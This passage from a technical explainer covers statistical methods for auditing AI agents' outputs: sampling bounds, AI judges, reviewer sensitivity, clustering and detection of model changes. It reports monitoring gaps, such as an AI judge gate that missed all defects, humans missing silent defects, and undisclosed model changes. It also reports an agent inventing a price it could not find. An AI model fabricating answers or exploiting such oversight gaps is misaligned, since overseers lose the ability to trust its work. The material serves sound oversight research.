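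4. The auditor finds the lowest threshold at which this bound exceeds the tolerance.
5. Experts label every item at or above that threshold, and the AI's labels stand for the rest.

Suppose an auditor has 2,000 AI labels, tolerates an error rate of 5 percent and makes 300 random draws. The upper bound on the error rate is below 5 percent with 8 mistakes in 300 draws, but above it with 9. The auditor therefore ranks the sampled mistakes from least to most uncertain and sets the threshold at the uncertainty of the ninth. If 900 of the 2,000 labels are at least that uncertain, experts label those 900 items. Including the sampled items below the threshold, experts supply about 1,050 labels instead of 2,000.

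The finished dataset then has a share of wrong labels no higher than the tolerance, with 95 percent confidence. This guarantee does not depend on how good the uncertainty scores are. The auditor also does not have to correct for calculating hundreds of bounds, because L(u) can only rise as u rises, so there is one lowest threshold at which L(u) exceeds the tolerance. The dataset can end up with too many mistakes only if the bound at that threshold is too low, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

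The same reasoning gives a stopping rule for the 2,000 transcripts. The AI's label is taken to be "sound" for every transcript, so a wrong label means a faulty transcript, and the scanner's suspicion score serves as the uncertainty score. The auditor reads 277 transcripts at random, then reads every transcript that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring faulty one in the sample. If the sample has no faulty transcripts, the audit ends. After repairs, 20 or more faulty transcripts can remain only if the sample missed all of the 20 lowest-scoring faulty transcripts, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent.

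If 40 transcripts are faulty and 38 of them are among the 500 most suspicious, the sample misses the other two about three times in four, and the auditor then reads at most about 700 transcripts. If the sample includes one of the two, the auditor has to read down the ranking as far as that error, which may mean reading most of the batch. An error in the sample determines how much further the auditor has to read, instead of failing the batch as it would under the zero-error rule.

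Candès and colleagues tested PAC labelling 1,000 times on each of several datasets with a tolerance of 5 percent. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and an older image classifier labelled the photographs. The last column shows the share of wrong labels that 95 percent of the runs did not exceed.

| Task | AI alone: wrong labels | Expert labels saved | PAC labelling: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 38% | 14% | 4.1% |
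| Headlines' stance on global warming | 25% | 28% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 18% | 3.8% |
| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 22% | 60% | 4.7% |

The AI was about as accurate on misinformation as on photographs, but the method saved 18 percent of the expert labels on misinformation and 60 percent on photographs. The uncertainty scores probably explain the difference. If an AI is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers, experts have to label almost everything. On the political bias task, the method saved 42 percent of the expert labels when it chose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article, compared with 14 percent with GPT-4o alone and 8 percent with Claude alone.

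A fixed cutoff has no such guarantee. When experts labelled only the items that GPT-4o gave an uncertainty of 10 percent or more, they skipped 63 percent of the items on global warming, but 10 percent of the labels on that topic were wrong. With a cutoff of 5 percent, they skipped less than 3 percent of the items on misinformation.

Candès and colleagues allow several ways to calculate the upper bound, and the choice matters when errors are rare. A bell-curve approximation adds a multiple of the sample's standard deviation to its average. If the sample contains no mistakes, both are zero, so the calculated bound is zero even though the true error rate may not be. An auditor with a low error tolerance should use an exact bound or a betting method instead.

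The guarantee also covers only the dataset the auditor started with, as *HyPAC* (2026), a later labelling method, points out. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) deals with a stream of cell-type labels, where the workflow can change unpredictably. It sends random cases to experts throughout and controls the error both for the whole stream and for the cases no expert reviews.

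### Correcting an AI's estimate

An auditor who wants to estimate the error rate can let the AI judge every output and use human checks to correct the total. This is prediction-powered estimation:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ [f + (R/π) × (Y − f)].

The sum runs over all N outputs. For each output, f is the AI's predicted probability of an error, R is 1 if a person checked it and 0 if not, π is its chance of being selected for checking, and Y is 1 if it contains an error and 0 if not.

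Suppose the scanner in the first example predicts 1 for each flagged transcript and 0 for each unflagged one. Its predictions add up to 200 faulty transcripts. The auditor read 100 of the flagged transcripts and found 85 sound, each of which subtracts 2 from the total. The one faulty transcript the auditor found among the unflagged ones adds 9. The result is 200 − 170 + 9 = 39, the same as before.

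These crude predictions gained nothing over simple weighting. The estimate is right on average even when the AI's predictions are bad, though bad predictions make it vary more from sample to sample. Predictions that are usually close to the truth make it vary less because the corrections are small. Even good predictions do not remove the jump of 9 when the auditor finds an error in an output that the AI rated correct with high confidence, and those errors are the ones that matter in a good batch.

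Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) combine this estimate with a confidence sequence in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, so the auditor can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. They developed the method for wildlife records, where conservation payments can depend on which species appear. The software groups the records, for instance by species label and camera station, and predicts each group's error rate from the checks so far. It then picks a group at random, favouring large and uncertain ones, and an expert checks a random record from it.

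The table shows the median number of checks needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, at 95.5 percent confidence. The Kenyan data contain 33,403 records. The first two rows use the same kind of interval.

| Method | Kenyan wildlife | Photos (CIFAR-10N) | Photos (ReImageNet) | Names in text (CleanCoNLL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New interval, predictions guide the checks | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
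| New interval, random checks | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Older confidence sequence, random checks | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |

Most of the improvement came from the better interval. Using the predictions to guide the checks saved a further 26 percent on the Kenyan data but only 4 percent on CleanCoNLL. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this guidance helps little when the groups are alike. It saved more, 36 to 71 percent, when they estimated scores that are much more sensitive to some errors than to others. For example, labelling a cow as a lion can inflate a measure of biodiversity, while confusing two common species hardly changes it.

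*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of items that several AI judges have scored. For each new item, the software sets the chance that a person will check it, with a fixed minimum. The software uses earlier human labels to learn where the human verdict is hardest to predict, and sends more of those items to people. Empirical likelihood, a way of reweighting the data, then determines how much the estimate relies on the AI scores.

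In one test, researchers estimated how often an AI model agreed with human preferences in 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Their method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best existing method. At the same width, it needed 15 percent fewer labels on political articles and 17 percent fewer on misinformation headlines.

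In simulations, having people check the items on which the AI judges were undecided worked about as well as having them check items at random, and checking those on which the judges disagreed worked markedly worse. Gao and colleagues also simulated judges that all failed on the same 8 percent of items. The confidence intervals still contained the true value at the stated rate, because their validity depends only on the random checks.

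Both methods are designed to produce intervals far too wide for the coding-agent audit. An estimate of 1 percent, plus or minus two percentage points, cannot show that the error rate is below 1 percent. Both also assume the human verdict is correct, an assumption that "Reviewers who miss errors" examines.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets an AI verdict count as evidence even if nobody checks it. Its procedure, SCALE, extends Wald's sequential test. For each item, it chooses between an AI verdict, a human verdict, and an AI verdict that a person may then check, based on the costs and the evidence so far. In numerical examples, it cost up to 39 percent less than the cheaper of all-human and all-AI testing. But the auditor must know how often the AI judge makes each kind of mistake, or measure it in a pilot where people judge the same items. If the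 coding agent changed after the pilot and the judge began to miss more errors, the guarantee could fail.

### Measuring rare violations at Pinterest

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest had run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy. The weight of each item in the daily draw is

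w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is its number of views and s is a risk score from the company's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly the draw favours popular and risky items, and the small positive number ε keeps every item selectable. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. A language model labels the sampled items, and the estimate then corrects for their different chances of selection.

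For three kinds of violation, the share of violating items was 6, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high in the samples as in samples that ignored the risk score. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues measured the effect on precision in a simulation where 0.5 percent of items violated the policy. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15 percent. At 4, however, the interval was almost three times as wide as at 1, because items with low scores were so unlikely to be sampled that the few included had very large weights.

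In another test, worsening the risk score to imitate an outdated model widened the interval by up to 63 percent, but the estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the true rate on average. Mistakes in the labels are more harmful because weighting cannot correct them. If one item in a thousand violates the policy and the language model wrongly flags one sound item in a thousand, about half of the reported violations are false.

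### The auditor who follows hunches

Experienced auditors often choose the next transcript because they noticed something odd in the last one. An audit done this way cannot estimate the average error rate, and Zhou and colleagues ask what it can establish instead.

They define a failure mode as a group of inputs, making up at least a given share of all inputs, on which the system's accuracy is below a required level. The auditor then tests two opposing hypotheses:

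- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found one.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that their way of choosing groups will lead them to a failure mode within a budget of m checks and keep them there. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit.

Before each check, the auditor chooses a group on a hunch, draws a case from it at random and bets that the system will get it wrong. The bets form an e-process, so the auditor may change groups and stop at any time.

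An auditor can find a failure quickly. Suppose the required accuracy is 85 percent and the auditor bets that the chosen group's accuracy is 50 percent. Each wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.15, or 3.3, and each right one by 0.5/0.85, or 0.59. If the group's accuracy is in fact 50 percent, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about ten cases.

Passing the system takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the mth check, no valid test can pass a good system more often than the test's permitted error rate, because an auditor who has found nothing so far might still find something within the budget. From the mth check on, the auditor bets that answers will be right. When the required accuracy is 85 percent, even the boldest bet, on perfect accuracy, needs 19 right answers in a row to reach 20. With a budget of 40, the system can pass at the 58th check at the earliest.

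A pass shows only that this auditor, using this method, had not settled on a failing group by the end of the budget. A claim about the whole system needs the assumption that Zhou and colleagues call asymptotic consistency, which is that whenever a failure mode exists, the auditor's choices eventually settle on groups that fail. An auditor who mixes random sampling with a model that learns from the results can meet this condition, but there is no reason to assume that an auditor relying on hunches alone does. Even when the condition holds, the two hypotheses become exact opposites only as the budget grows without limit.

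One experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions to simulate a system that was weak in chemistry. An auditor who knew about the weakness could prove it within 15 to 25 checks. The paper's statement that an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion with "as few as 20 observations" is based on cases like this. Automated auditors without that knowledge needed more checks, and those that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the flawed system. These passes were correct about the auditors' own searches, but they were easy to mistake for evidence that the system was sound.

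A second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, above the required 83 percent, but 11 of its 28 categories fell short, the worst at 58 percent. An audit of overall agreement alone would therefore have passed the system. The best automated auditor learned to focus on the weak categories.

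An auditor of the 2,000 transcripts can follow hunches and still bound the residual error rate. They might read 200 transcripts they choose and have the company repair the faulty ones. Those 200 then take the place of the flagged group. If the auditor reads 250 of the other 1,800 at random and finds no faults, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 20 faulty transcripts remain.

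## Reviewers who miss errors

Every rule so far assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read. When reviewers miss errors, the rules limit only the rate of detected errors, which can be well below the true rate.

### Adjusting the sample for sensitivity

Sensitivity, written s, is the probability that a reviewer flags an output that does contain an error. If a share p of outputs is wrong, a random check turns up an error with probability s × p instead of p. The zero-error formula becomes

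n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s × p).

At a tolerance of 1 percent, reviewers who catch 70 percent of errors need 427 clean checks instead of 299. The last column of the table shows the result if the auditor of the 2,000 transcripts doesn't adjust for missed errors and stops after 277 clean readings.

| Sensitivity | Clean checks, unlimited supply | Batch of 2,000 | Reading time for the 2,000 | Chance that 277 readings pass 20 faulty transcripts |
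|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 277 | 92 hours | 5% |
| 90% | 332 | 308 | 103 hours | 7% |
| 70% | 427 | 397 | 132 hours | 13% |
| 50% | 598 | 556 | 185 hours | 24% |
| 30% | 998 | 927 | 309 hours | 43% |

Other rules need the same adjustment. If reviewers catch 70 percent of errors, an auditor who wants to show that the true error rate is below 1 percent has to run an acceptance plan or a betting test against a tolerance of about 0.7 percent. Missed errors also lower the recall of a ranked search. If reviewers read 95 percent of the faulty transcripts but miss the errors in 30 percent of those, the search finds only about 67 percent of all faulty transcripts.

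Extra checks solve the problem only if the auditor knows s, the share of errors that reviewers catch. An auditor who assumes s is 70 percent and reads 427 outputs has an 18 percent chance of passing work with a 1 percent error rate if s is actually 40 percent. If reviewers catch less than about 14 percent of errors, reading all 2,000 transcripts without finding one is not enough to rule out 20 faulty transcripts at 95 percent confidence.

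For some errors, s is zero. The agent may have made a decision in reasoning that the transcript omits, or broken a customer's requirement that the reviewer didn't know about. The review results would be the same whether none of the transcripts had such an error or all of them did, so no sample size can bound how often these errors occur. An auditor can only state which kinds of error the reviewers could recognise and look for the others by different means, such as running the code.

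### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Reviewers also flag some sound outputs. If a second person examines every flag, these false alarms cost only time. If nobody does, the share of outputs flagged may be higher or lower than the error rate. Correcting it requires the specificity, which is the probability that a reviewer passes a sound output. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening:

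true error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose an AI judge flags 120 of the 2,000 transcripts, or 6 percent, with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 96 percent. The corrected rate is 0.02/0.66, or 3.0 percent, which is about 61 faulty transcripts. The judge caught about 42 of those, and its other 78 flags were false alarms.

When errors are rare, the estimated number of faulty transcripts depends mostly on the specificity. With the same 120 flags, the estimate would be 90 at a specificity of 97 percent and 31 at 95 percent.

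An auditor has to estimate both figures from outputs that people have labelled as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its variance is

[a(1 − a)/n + e² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − e)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)².

Here a is the share of the n outputs that were flagged, e is the corrected error rate and c is the specificity. People have labelled m₁ faulty outputs and m₀ sound ones. With 100 of each, the 95 percent interval in the example runs from 0 to 8 percent. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so most of the labelling effort should go to sound outputs.

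The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J, so its estimates are less precise when the judge is weak. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60 percent, J is 0.2, and the formula multiplies any inaccuracy in the share flagged by five. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, simulated such a judge and found Rogan–Gladen intervals about ten times as wide as those of the best alternatives, which include a tuned version of prediction-powered estimation that gives the AI's verdicts less weight when they are poor. The simulations covered true rates from 10 to 90 percent, so they do not show how the methods compare when errors are rare.

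Unlike prediction-powered estimation, the older formula still works if the human labels come from a batch with a different error rate, as Lee and colleagues show. It does require the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same, and they may not. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two other models' answers to biology questions. J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models gave a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

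For the coding-agent audit, it is probably better to use the human labels on a plain random sample. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected AI judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. At an error rate of 1 percent, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to be above 99 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition at any error rate, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark.

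### A gate that reported no failures

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it passed. The gate reported no failures in 100 conversations. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects.

The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot correct such a result. When nothing is flagged, the numerator is the specificity minus 1, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. The "one in five" in the title comes from other batches. In one, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, and the pooled figure was about 18 percent.

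The judge had detected many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. But the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and nobody had connected it to the judge's notes or scores. The scoring form was also too coarse. It had three headings, none for cart contents or order confirmation, and 113 of the 114 notes about such faults ended up under "brand voice". The zero therefore reflects how the company set up the system more than what the model could detect. An auditor who relies on an automatic check should test the whole pipeline with known failures, including the step that turns a verdict into an alarm.

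The human readers also missed defects. Two annotators separately read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect. They still agreed on 90 percent of the conversations because most had no defect. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence of high sensitivity.

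### How many errors people catch

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and made one up, and only three of the six participants noticed.

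The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants caught 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a cited summary, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The study tested the designs on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

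For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and recruited 12 new people. Each person judged four runs with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73 percent with the old interface and 77 percent with the new. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that accuracy rose only because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface and 4.8 with the new. They had about five minutes per run, so an auditor with more time might do better.

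The figures for coding work are similar. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8 percent) in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had done, they resolved 18 of 35 (51.4 percent) in the second. Practice may account for part of the improvement.

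The researchers traced where each of the 71 attempts broke down:

- In 65, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory test.
- In 40, that checking concerned a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, it produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In 30, the participant recognised the defect, and in 26 of those they fixed it.

Two more participants fixed a defect in other ways. An auditor has to notice errors but not repair them, so the relevant sensitivity is about 32 out of 71, or 45 percent. Most people who failed had checked something, but usually not the thing that was wrong. In five cases they misread evidence that was on the screen.

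Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of failure, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Programming skill was a better indicator. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

One result is especially worrying for audits of work with few errors. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the second figure comes from six people. If the effect is real, a reviewer who has just read 100 clean transcripts may be much less alert than these experiments indicate, because at least half of the participants' tasks contained an error.

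Long transcripts are harder to judge consistently. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), Qi, Yin and colleagues had three annotators locate the earliest decisive mistake in each of 486 failed agent runs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.91 for customer-service and similar runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding runs, which averaged 120. The coding runs also differed in subject, so length may not be the whole cause. The annotators knew that every run had failed. An auditor must first decide whether there is an error at all, which is probably harder.

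### Measuring sensitivity with planted errors

An auditor can measure sensitivity by mixing transcripts with known errors into the reviewers' pile without telling them which ones they are. The share the reviewers catch is an estimate of s. The auditor removes the planted transcripts before counting the real results.

The estimate of s is also uncertain. Suppose reviewers catch 41 of 50 planted errors, or 82 percent. If s were known to be 82 percent, a tolerance of 1 percent would require 364 clean checks. But the auditor can only be 97.5 percent confident that s is at least 68.6 percent. This uses half of the permitted 5 percent risk, leaving 2.5 percent for the sample, so the audit needs 537 clean checks, plus the time spent on the 50 planted transcripts.

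A bigger difficulty is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Researchers planted all the silent defects in the Python study, and the share that participants resolved ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. An auditor who happened to plant only the easier kind would plan 398 clean checks, compared with 3,744 for the harder kind. Dissanayake and colleagues did not foresee this spread when they piloted the tasks.

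Errors from earlier batches are more realistic than invented ones, but somebody has already found them, so they are probably easier to catch than average. Errors discovered later, through customer complaints or failures in use, are better because they include some that reviewers missed. The auditor should report sensitivity separately for each kind of error and plan for the lowest sensitivity among the kinds that matter. The auditor should also spread planted errors through the whole review, since a test on the first morning is weak evidence of sensitivity in the third week.

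### Reading each transcript twice

If two reviewers each catch 70 percent of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.3², or 91 percent. At a tolerance of 1 percent, adding the second reviewer lowers the required number of clean outputs from 427 to 328. But reading each of those outputs twice takes 656 readings, while a single reviewer needs only 427. A single reviewer needs fewer readings at any sensitivity, because a second reading of the same output adds only the errors the first one missed.

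Double reading is more useful when the aim is to find and repair errors, or to estimate sensitivity from the overlap between reviewers, as in capture-recapture. Shared blind spots reduce its value in both cases. Suppose half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 95 percent chance of catching an easy error and a 45 percent chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer still catches 70 percent of errors on average, but the pair catches only 85 percent of all errors and misses 30 percent of the hard ones.

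The second reviewer must read everything the first one read, without seeing the first verdict. A reviewer who looks only at flagged transcripts can remove false alarms but cannot find errors the first reviewer missed. In one batch of the coffee-ordering study, for example, a second stage of review confirmed 85 of 147 suspected problems and refuted 22. That made the list more reliable but could not show how many problems were missing from it.

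### Evidence scores that allow for reviewer error

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build reviewer error into an anytime-valid test. A person examines an AI's claim through a series of checks and sets two bounds before each one. The first, q, is the highest chance that a correctly performed check would pass a false claim. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

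1 − c × (1 − q).

The evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this quantity. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 20 and rejects it at the first failed check. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 5 percent, no matter how the AI adapts its answers.

An auditor can apply this to the claim that fewer than 1 percent of transcripts are faulty. If the claim is false, a random transcript is sound with probability at most 0.99, so q is 0.99. With c at 0.7, each clean reading divides the score by 0.993, and the score reaches 20 after 427 readings. The adjusted zero-error formula gives the same number, but this method allows c to change during the audit. If the auditor expects tired reviewers to catch only half of the errors after the first 200 readings, the later readings add less evidence and the total rises to 518.

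The rule is only as reliable as the value used for c. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc take the bounds as given, and their simulations used a second AI model in place of a human reviewer. Their proof also requires c to hold at every stage of the review and for any answer the AI might give, including one written to mislead. An average score on planted errors does not show that c meets these conditions.

They also calculate when several easy checks are better than one hard one. In their example, a person verifies the product of two matrices. Multiplying the matrices out is an exact test, but if the person gets it right only 94 percent of the time, the risk of accepting a wrong product can be as high as 6 percent. Five simpler checks, each of which would expose a wrong product at least half the time, lower that maximum risk to 3.3 percent. The minimum chance of accepting a correct product also falls,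 from 94 to 91 percent, because each extra check is another chance to make a mistake. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each check is, but by the same reasoning, transcript reviewers may do better with narrow questions, such as whether the agent altered a test, than with the question of whether the whole run looks right.

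## Errors that cluster, change over time or differ in severity

An agent's errors often share a cause. If one of its tools returns outdated data, every transcript that relies on the tool may be wrong. A blog post by the software company Prove AI describes a similar problem in AI systems that read invoices. A system that misreads the tax field on one supplier's layout will probably misread it on every invoice from that supplier. If 3 of 200 sampled invoices are wrong, the overall error rate is about 1.5 percent, but the rate could be near 100 percent for one supplier and near zero for the rest.

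### When clustering weakens a bound

For a fixed batch, the guarantee does not depend on how the agent fails. A random sample of 277 transcripts is as likely to miss 20 faulty ones that share a broken tool as 20 with unrelated faults. Prove AI's claim that sampling arithmetic assumes errors are scattered independently is therefore too strong in this case.

Clustering does matter when the auditor samples whole groups. Suppose the batch consists of 200 tasks that the agent attempted ten times each. Reading all ten runs of a task together is quicker, because the reviewer has to understand the task only once, so the auditor picks 28 tasks at random and reads 280 transcripts. If the 20 faulty transcripts come from 20 different tasks, this sample misses them all about 4 percent of the time. If they are all the runs of two tasks, the chance of missing them is

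(172 × 171) / (200 × 199) = 0.74.

To bring that down to 5 percent, the auditor would have to read 155 tasks, or 1,550 transcripts.

Statisticians describe clustering by the correlation r between outputs in the same group. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outputs from different groups, and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. With m outputs from each group, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × r.

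The auditor multiplies the ordinary sample size by the design effect, as *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 3.7, so the number of clean checks required for a tolerance of 1 percent rises from 299 to about 1,100.

The formula describes the variance of an estimated rate, so it is only approximate for a rule that allows no errors, and here it overestimates the sample needed. Under the beta-binomial model, a common way to let each task have its own error rate, 70 tasks with ten clean runs each would be enough. That is still 700 runs to read, compared with 299 if each run came from a different task.

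Correlations of 0.3 and above are realistic for agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. The correlation between runs of the same question was 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. At 0.77, the design effect for ten runs is about 8. These figures reflect large differences in difficulty between questions, so rare faults in routine coding may cluster more or less.

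Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high correlation as a good sign because it means the agent is consistent, but it also means that an auditor learns little from repeating the same task. In their example of 400 runs with strong clustering, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

Acceptance plans also need to account for clustering. Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, designed checks on household records kept by health workers in Rwanda. A sample of 20 households was enough if each came from a different worker. Visiting fewer workers saves travel but requires more households. With a correlation of 0.1, the plan needed 36 households from four workers, 45 from three, or 136 from two. The last option was impossible because each worker had only 40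 to 60 households. If the true correlation is higher than the planners assumed, the risks can exceed their limits, especially when the sample contains few groups. Bakeer and Jäger (2025), in *Quality Control and Structural Reliability*, warn that ignoring correlation between successive samples of building materials can make the chance of acceptance look too favourable.

Clustering also matters when the auditor draws conclusions about future work. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a sample from a much larger supply. The 9,622 questions in the reading test DROP concern only 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions carry about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such calculations, attributes the threefold difference to repeated answers to the same question,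 but Miller measured it on different questions about shared passages.

If the auditor read all 2,000 transcripts and found no errors, the batch's error rate would be zero. But the batch covers only 200 tasks, so errors could still occur in up to 1.5 percent of new tasks, at 95 percent confidence.

When an error turns up, the auditor should look for others with the same cause. Prove AI notes that a larger random sample finds a cluster only a little more reliably, while a targeted review finds it at once. If the fault lies in one tool, the auditor can read every transcript that used the tool and have the company repair the faulty ones. As with any corrected error, the auditor may not then treat the rest of the original sample as clean, and must draw a new random sample from the remaining transcripts. An auditor who wants the option of a second sample should split the 5 percent risk between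 the two in advance, which raises the number of error-free transcripts required in the first sample from 277 to 336.

### A bound for every group

A batch that passes at 1 percent may still contain a group with a much higher error rate. An auditor can bound the error rate in each group separately, but the number of transcripts to review rises quickly. The table assumes that the 2,000 transcripts cover ten kinds of task, with 200 transcripts each, and that the auditor finds no errors.

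| Claim | Readings per group | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole batch below 1% | – | 277 |
| Every group below 5%, one verdict | 51 | 510 |
| Every group below 5%, ten separate bounds | 81 | 810 |
| Every group below 1%, one verdict | 155 | 1,550 |
| Every group below 1%, ten separate bounds | 186 | 1,860 |

As with several kinds of error, the auditor has to divide the 5 percent risk only when reporting separate bounds. If each of the ten bounds had a 5 percent risk, the chance that at least one was wrong could reach 40 percent. The third and fifth rows therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which allows each bound a risk of 0.5 percent.

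The auditor should also define the groups before reading the outputs. Someone who searches the results for a group that looks clean, or unusually bad, is in effect testing every group they could have chosen.

### When the agent or its work changes

An error bound for one batch of outputs no longer applies to new outputs if the company changes the model, the prompt or the tools, or if users start asking for different things.

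The company may not know that the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. The researchers recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, from 7 of the 10 providers. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

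Newer monitors need only the model's text output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two next words are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model alters how often each appears. The method costs a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses ordinary prompts and accumulates evidence with e-values, the building blocks of e-processes, so a company can check the results continuously.

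An alarm from such a monitor is a reason to audit again, but it doesn't show that the agent now makes more errors. A monitor that keeps sending the same prompts also cannot detect a change in what users ask for.

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test for a change in a particular behaviour. Each prompt goes to both the old and the new model, and a scoring program rates the two answers from 0 to 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network, trained on earlier results, then bets that the scores will differ. After each prompt, the wealth is multiplied by

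(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε,

where b and b′ are the old and new models' scores, φ is the network's output and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If the change is no larger than ε, the wealth is an e-process, so an alarm at 20 keeps the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent however long the test runs.

The researchers deliberately undid the safety training in versions of a Llama model. With no tolerance for change, the test detected almost 80 percent of the least altered versions within 2,000 samples, and false alarms stayed below 5 percent. In another experiment, the researchers set the tolerance to the change in translation quality caused by adding examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama from a much better translation model in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples.

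Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers. The test also needs a scoring program, which auditors lack for many coding faults.

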